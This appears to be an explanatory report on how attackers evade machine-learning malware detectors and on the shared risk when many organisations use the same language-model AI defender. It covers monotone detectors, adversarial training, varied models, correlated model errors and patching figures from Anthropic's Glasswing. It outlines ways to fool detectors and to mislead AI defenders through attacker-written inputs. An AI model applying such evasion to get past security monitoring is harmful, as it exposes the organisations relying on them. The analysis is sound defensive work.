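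An attacker who owns the whole product can test his files against every layer, so he will look for those 8%. This takes him more work, because the monitor checks behaviour, and a password stealer still has to read the passwords after he adds text to it. But each layer also raises its own false alarms, so three layers that each flag 0.1% of harmless files could together flag up to 0.3%.

Elastic uses several layers of defense against vulnerable drivers. Its product has rules for known vulnerable drivers, checks a blocklist before a driver can load, and raises an alert when a driver first appears in a company's network. These alerts can catch vulnerable drivers that nobody has reported, but they also bother staff with harmless new ones.

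If all these layers run on the same machine, attackers who gain kernel access through a flawed driver can still switch off the rules, the monitor and the learned detector together. One driver they have used came from a security product, Avast's tool for finding hidden malware. Help Net Security reports that the driver let attackers shut down protected programs and was found in intrusions involving the Cuba ransomware.

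### Detectors that give no credit for harmless content

Skylight's bypass worked because harmless text could outweigh evidence of harm. A monotone detector prevents this. When an attacker adds content to a file, the suspicion score can rise or stay the same, but it can never fall. If *S* is the set of features in a file and *A* is any set of added features,

score(*S* with *A* added) ≥ score(*S*)

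The simplest way to build such a detector is to forbid negative weights. The points detector from the earlier example would still add points for suspicious features but no longer subtract any for harmless ones. The password stealer would still score 4 with the ten harmless features added, so the detector would block it.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) applied the restriction to neural networks. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), a study partly by researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky, used monotone models on logs of what a program does. With these models, malware cannot lower its score by mixing in harmless activity. The antivirus product can also act while the program is still running, because nothing the program does later can lower the score.

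A vendor could instead use only features that attackers find hard to change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) dismisses this option for malware because attackers can easily change almost every feature, at least in part. It also shows that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one if the designer first processes the features suitably.

Making a detector monotone reduces its accuracy, because it can no longer use signs that a file is harmless. If a harmless program contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector has to give it at least as high a score. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), Incer and colleagues reported that the detection rate of their early monotone malware detector fell by about 13%.

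Herzog and colleagues tested the idea on 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. Five simulated attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The weakest attacker chose pieces at random, while the strongest knew the whole model and always picked the piece that lowered the score most. Against ordinary detectors, the random attacker succeeded 62% of the time on average and the strongest 96%, but none of the five succeeded against a monotone detector.

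The table shows how much protecting a detector worsens its performance when nobody attacks. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector both catches most of the malware and raises few false alarms.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, which adds up points | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
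| Conventional neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Herzog and colleagues' own design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

Their design loses least because it takes maximums over the features instead of adding them up. It gives each feature a series of values and keeps only the highest value in each position. If a malicious feature has the value 4 in some position and ten harmless ones have −1, the sum is −6 but the maximum is still 4. So only the last step, which combines the highest values into a score, needs the ban on negative weights. The design can also use features that did not exist when the researchers trained it, whereas the other detectors work from a fixed list of 10,000.

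All the scores are low, even for the ordinary detectors, partly because Android apps changed a great deal over the test period. The researchers calculated how the added code would change the features instead of building and running every altered app. That probably favours the attackers, so it does not weaken the result for monotone detectors.

The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only added content. An attacker who knows that a detector is monotone will compress, encrypt or otherwise hide the suspicious parts instead of adding harmless code. Windows detectors also use many features that do more than list what a file contains, such as the proportion of each byte value. Adding text lowers the proportion of every byte value absent from that text, so a detector that uses these proportions needs other precautions. A monotone detector that ignored byte proportions would have stopped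 Skylight's added text, but perhaps not a disguised version of the same malware.

### Training on altered examples

A vendor can also use adversarial training, which means altering malware as an attacker would, labelling the results as malicious, and training the detector on them. The detector can still use evidence that a program is harmless, so this need not reduce accuracy as much as the ban on negative weights does. But *StratDef* (2022) describes adversarial training as unable to protect against unseen threats, and therefore proposes switching between several models.

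Herzog and colleagues tested a form of this training too. Each month, analysts labelled the 400 apps that each detector was least sure about, and the detector learned from those labels. In one experiment, the strongest attacker altered every malicious app first, so the detector could learn from altered malware. This helped some detectors a great deal. The attack's success rate fell from about 97% to 25% against the ordinary version of the researchers' own design, but stayed at 100% against DREBIN, a well-known linear detector.

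The attacker then kept altering each app until the detector assigned its wrong verdict such high confidence that it would not send the app to the analysts. The F1 score of the researchers' ordinary version, which had dropped from 48.1 to 36.7 under the first attack, fell to 30.3. The monotone version's score stayed at 38.4 throughout. On these figures, the ordinary version would be better for a vendor whose customers mostly face unaltered malware, and the monotone version would be better for one whose customers face constant evasion.

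A vendor that tests its detector only against the attack used in training will overestimate the protection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses a harder test, in which attacks refine each change over 20 steps instead of the five used in training. It also tests whether training against one kind of attack helps against another. A vendor needs both tests because a real attacker can choose a stronger method or a different one.

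### Different models for different customers

If every customer had a different model, an attacker could no longer rely on their own copy to predict the verdict of the victim's model. This would apply artificial diversity to the model instead of the memory layout.

Giving customers different models helps less when the models share weaknesses. Suppose a vendor divides its customers evenly among ten models that differ as much as Nasr and colleagues' versions of Magika, so that an evasion succeeds 90% of the time on the model it was built for and 35% of the time on each of the others. It would then succeed against about 40% of customers, on average, instead of 90%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the figure would be only 9% if the evasion never worked on the other nine models.

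The attacker can also buy more copies. If each copy comes with one of the ten models at random, ten purchases would give him about 6.5 different models on average. He could then look for an alteration that fools all of them, as Nasr and colleagues did. An attacker who needs only one victim, like Flake's thief, may benefit from the variety. If an alteration has an independent 10% chance of fooling each model, it has a 65% chance of fooling at least one of the ten.

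Secret keys, like the one in Google's repair of Magika, might make the variation more effective. If a vendor gave each customer a different key, an attacker who extracted his own would learn little about anyone else's. But a vendor with thousands of keys would have to train a model for each and check every model for false alarms.

A cheaper option, called a moving-target defence, is to put several models in each product and vary which one is used. *StratDef* selects models that differ from one another, so that a file that evades one is less likely to evade another. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) lists other versions, such as regenerating the models regularly. But the attacker's copy of the product contains all the models, so he can test his file against each one. Even if he can fool only one in five, and the product picks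 one at random for each scan, a file sent to 1,000 customers will get through to about 200 of them. A later scan would probably catch the file, but perhaps only after it had run.

### Which kind of universal bypass each defence limits

Some defences mainly stop an attacker from reusing an alteration on other malicious files, while others limit its reuse on other installations or products.

| Defence | Many malicious files | Every installation | Different products |
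|---|---|---|---|
| Central updating | Stops a known alteration after the repair | Protects each copy once it installs the repair | Helps only if vendors share what they learn |
| Several layers | Stops files that another layer recognises | Little effect if all copies have the same layers | Some effect if vendors choose different layers |
| Monotone detector | Stops added content, but not removal or disguise | Gives every copy the same protection | Protects only the products that use it |
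| Training on altered examples | Limits the kinds of alteration in the training | Little effect, since every copy has the same model | Little effect |
| Different models for customers | Little effect on any single model | Limits reuse if the models have different blind spots | No direct effect |

The last column is the weakest because each vendor controls only its own product. Elastic does a little more by publishing every rule it generates for vulnerable drivers. Other vendors can use these rules to close the same gap in their products, although attackers can read the rules too.

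## AI systems deployed as identical defenders

Many security teams now give part of their work to AI systems built on language models, which can read logs, run other programs and explain what they find. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), lists their uses in finance: looking for abnormal behaviour, uncovering payment fraud, sorting alerts, isolating compromised machines and searching code for flaws. One reason to use them is speed. The paper cites a CrowdStrike estimate that intruders now need only 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they enter to others.

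If thousands of organisations rely on the same system, an attacker might deceive all of them at once. The argument for this danger has four premises:

1. Copies of one AI system respond alike to like inputs.
2. An attacker can obtain the system or a close substitute.
3. A weakness he finds in private also works on the deployed copies.
4. He can use it before anyone repairs it.

The argument requires all four premises. Most of the evidence concerns language models used for tasks other than defense, or flaws in ordinary software, so each premise still depends partly on the comparison with antivirus products.

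| Premise | What the evidence about AI covers | What rests on analogy with antivirus |
|---|---|---|
| Copies respond alike | Different language models often give the same wrong answers to quiz questions | Copies of one AI defender miss the same attacks |
| An attacker can obtain the system | Some models are free to download, and vendors restrict others | Access to the model is enough to find its weaknesses |
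| The weakness works on deployed copies | Criminals prepared an exploit for popular software, apparently with AI help | A trick that deceives one AI defender deceives the others |
| He uses it before repair | Thousands of reported flaws in ordinary software have no known patch | Weaknesses in an AI defender stay open as long |

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models fail in different ways. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking run by Stanford University. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a second ranking, with 349 models and more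 options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

On Helm, a shared company added about two percentage points to a pair of models' agreement, but making one of the two more accurate by one standard deviation (a typical difference between models) added more than five. A customer who buys the two best models from two vendors may therefore get less variety than expected, much as Ron and colleagues found with coding tools. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

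The 60% figure does not apply directly to a detector that only answers "harmful" or "harmless". Such a detector can be wrong about a given file in only one way, so two that both err on it always agree. The relevant measure for these detectors is how often both err on the same file. The 60% figure is more relevant to an AI defender that chooses among several explanations for an alert, because a second model may confirm the first one's mistake. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

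They also simulated companies that use language models to screen applicants for the same job description, with each company interviewing the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 companies ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If they all used the same model, the share would be 75%, since every company would interview the same quarter. When each company picked one of 20 models at random, the share was about 20%, still far above the independent rate. Some of that 20% were presumably weak applicants whom any good screener would reject, so the figure doesn't measure shared error alone.

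### What makes copies of one system differ

Kim and colleagues compared different models, so their results provide little evidence about copies of one model in different organisations. Copies of Cylance's detector gave a file the same score because the file was their only input. An AI defender also receives records of activity on the customer's network and follows the customer's instructions. A bank might tell it to isolate any machine that contacts an unknown server, while a hospital might require a doctor's approval first. The same malicious file could then lead to immediate isolation at the bank and a request for approval at the hospital. Copies may also have different tools, and one that can look up who normally uses an account may notice a theft that another cannot check for.

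Identical copies of a language model can respond differently to the same attack. Each copy builds its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from the likely candidates, a process called sampling. If an attack deceives the system in 60% of runs, it would get past about 600 of 1,000 identical copies.

A customer could also run the system three times on each alert and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent, this helps against attacks that deceive the system less than half the time, but it makes attacks that succeed more often than that even more likely to work. For example, a 30% chance of deception falls to about 22%, but a 60% chance rises to about 65%.

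Sampling may produce less variety than its randomness suggests. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Wu and colleagues, who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the sampling settings or the instructions did not fix this. AI defenders probably don't match each other as exactly as copies of an antivirus model do, but they could still all share a flaw in the model's reasoning.

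### When every buyer chooses the best system

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines whether this can do harm when nobody attacks the algorithm and nothing unusual happens.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two companies that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each company can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either company's own judgement, but it would give both companies the same ranking. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both companies choose the algorithm and both would have done better without it.

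Invented numbers show how this can happen. The table gives the expected quality of the person a company hires.

| | Other company judges for itself | Other company uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Company judges for itself | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Company uses the algorithm | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Each company gains 0.2 by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both use it and get 7.4, although both would get 7.5 if they relied on their own judgement.

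The loss falls on the company that hires second. If both companies use the algorithm, that company gets the algorithm's second choice, including any mistake in the ranking. If it judges independently, it gets a fresh chance to find the best person left. The first of the two conditions describes when that chance is valuable. If two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice of either one is better on average than its own second choice. The other condition is that a company hiring second does better when the company before it used a less accurate ranking.

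The theorem does not carry over directly to security. Two companies can both block the same malware, although they cannot both hire the same person, so neither loses anything when the other's detector is right. The theorem is more useful for showing that buyers who each sensibly choose the best product can together leave everyone worse off. Felten feared the same outcome when he described the monoculture penalty.

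Even in hiring, the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much overall quality a market can lose in this way. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in the markets it studies, but leaves the question open for other models. None of this work includes an attacker who looks for the algorithm's mistakes and reuses them.

### Downloadable models and vendor-held models

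If an organisation builds its defender on an open-weight model, attackers can study that central part of the system offline, though not the organisation's instructions, tools and records. When only the vendor runs the model, attackers have to run their tests where the vendor can see them, but they can open an ordinary customer account if the vendor sells the model to the public.

Vendors restrict some models to users they have vetted. On 6 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reorganised its programme for security professionals, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Members face fewer safeguards than other customers, and all of them can use Mythos 5.1, from the company's most capable family of models for cyber work. The least restricted tier is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers,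 each of which Anthropic vets with the US government. An attacker who wanted to study a defender built on Mythos would have to pass the vetting, steal a member's access or use a substitute model.

Such restricted models may have only a short lead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. Adrian and colleagues report that it scored 84% on a test of building exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the previous leading model. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced security models with similar abilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he gave no measurements. If he is right, restricting Mythos won't protect anyone for long, because attackers could find flaws just as well with other models.

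An attacker can use a substitute model of similar ability to help find flaws in the software that a defender guards. To deceive the defender itself, the attacker needs a model that makes the same mistakes, which is a stricter requirement. More accurate models share more errors, but on HELM the average pair chose different wrong answers 40% of the time. Most evasions built on one version of Magika failed against another version with the same design. A different company's language model would probably be even less useful for building evasions, unless the attacker refined the method on several models.

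### An exploit prepared for mass use

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes criminals who had prepared an attack in private and planned to use it on many victims at once. Their exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. It bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after a password, but the attackers still needed a valid user name and password.

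Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained tutorial-like explanations, a textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which it thinks may have prevented the attack.

The flaw was a logic error, an exception that a programmer had hard-coded. Google's investigators consider language models good at finding such errors because a model can compare what the programmer intended with what the code allows. Older testing tools mainly detect crashes and unsafe data handling. Address randomisation, the usual form of artificial diversity, does not stop exploits of logic errors, so AI-assisted attackers may turn to these flaws.

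This is good evidence that a weakness found in private can threaten every copy of an ordinary program, but weaker evidence about AI defenders. The administration tool made the same check for every user, while an AI defender's response depends on its instructions and the rest of its input.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Anthropic's search for flaws in other people's software provides the fullest record of how finding flaws compares with fixing them. In April 2026, the company began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic searched open-source projects itself.

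Anthropic's public count on 22 May was 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to open-source projects and 97 known patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Over those five months, Anthropic disclosed between six and seven vulnerabilities for each additional known patch.

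Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives reasons for the small number of patches in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally have before publication, and some had patched flaws without announcing it. But many were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this probably counts only finished patches, which would make the true delay longer.

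The record is uncertain because Anthropic's count of patched flaws is much higher than the number in its ledger of individual findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September the count was 421 but the ledger had only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. By 9 November the count was 629 and the ledger had reached 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches before September, which may explain part of the gap.

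VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a ratio of less than 1%. This makes repair look worse than it is, because the larger figure appears to be Anthropic's total of "candidates", which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. A fairer comparison would use the flaws that Anthropic has disclosed to maintainers.

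Checking takes much of the time. By May, Anthropic and six outside security firms had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as serious. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. That service leaves the checking to the maintainers.

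Companies that repair their own code are much faster than the open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. The open-source projects patched about three a day between May and November. The two groups' flaws may have differed in severity, but the companies had the clear advantage of not having to wait for volunteers to read a stranger's report.

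An AI vendor that repairs its own defender is in a similar position to those companies. It needs time to retrain and check the model, but it can then replace the model on its servers without waiting for customers. The slow repair of open-source software is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a defender on a vendor's servers will be fixed. It is a better guide for a downloaded model, which each customer has to replace.

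Slow repair is dangerous only if attackers also find the flaws. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. This suggests that attackers don't use most flaws soon after their discovery, although victims may have missed some attacks. Anthropic expects the situation to get worse. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a reported flaw is less likely to stay secret. It will agree on a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

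Defenders can also reduce the danger without finding each flaw. In October, Anthropic examined 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that outsiders could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, even though that code was supposed to be switched off. The project closed off the code in its next version, which made any undiscovered flaws in it much harder to attack.

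### Dependence on a few suppliers

The IMF warned on 7 May 2026, in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, that such attacks could spread through the financial system. It said that banks share software, cloud services and payment networks, and that AI makes attackers more likely to find and exploit a common weakness at many banks at once. It added that relying on a few AI models increases the impact of any weakness in one of them. The IMF saw some protection in the limited availability of the most capable models and in banks' specialised software, which is harder to attack than open-source code, but expected both protections to erode quickly.

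Adrian and colleagues distinguish between sharing a technology and sharing a supplier. Two banks that download the same open-weight model share its weaknesses, but each runs its own copy, so a breakdown at one does not stop the other. If they instead use the same vendor's service, they share the model's weaknesses and also depend on the vendor's servers. When the service fails, both lose their defender even if nobody has deceived it, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled many customers' computers at once in 2024.

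These warnings are based on reasoning about how banks are connected, not on a count of how many use the same AI defender. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of such dependence are scarce and that supervisors' coverage is uneven.

In July the IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) advised authorities to map which institutions depend on which AI suppliers and to plan for outages that affect many institutions at once. It also advised against policies that favour a small set of approved providers. That advice is hard to reconcile with programmes like Anthropic's, which keep a capable model away from attackers by admitting only approved defenders, who then rely on the same supplier. A regulator that wants both restricted access and a variety of suppliers would need several vendors with comparable restricted models,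 and those models might still share errors.

### Defenders that investigate and learn

A defender that can investigate may gather more evidence before it decides, unlike a detector that only scores files. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made phone calls in the customer's name. Anthropic does not explain what the model did or what the bank's staff would have noticed without it, so the case shows that a bank has used such a system for this work, but not how much protection it added.

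Investigation should make a universal bypass harder to build. Text from a game can change a file's score but not the record of which machine sent the file or what the program did after it started. An attacker would have to deceive the defender about each of these. With an 80% chance of success for each of three independent sources, he would succeed for all three only 51% of the time. The records also differ between customers, so a false account that is believable at one company may contradict the records at another.

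This advantage disappears if the attacker controls the sources or if the model routinely dismisses a certain kind of evidence. In the second case, every copy could collect different facts and still reach the same wrong conclusion. An investigating system also reads more material that an attacker may have written than a simple scanner does, so the attacker has more chances to mislead it. It can also isolate machines or block accounts, so a false alarm shared by many copies could interrupt work at many organisations. Adrian and colleagues want humans to keep overseeing AI defenders, although requiring a person to approve each action would slow the systems down.

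Retraining limits how long an attacker's private research stays useful. If an attacker needs 20 days to find a weakness and the vendor replaces the model every 30 days, the attacker has at most 10 days to use it, unless the new model has the same weakness. It may, because a model trained on mostly the same data can make many of the same mistakes.

How the vendor retrains also affects how alike the copies are. The vendor can collect reports from all its customers and train one new model. What the model learns from the first victim then protects the rest, but every customer receives the same remaining weaknesses. Alternatively, the vendor can let each customer's copy learn from local records. The copies would gradually diverge, but a copy that had never encountered a particular attack would learn nothing from those that had.
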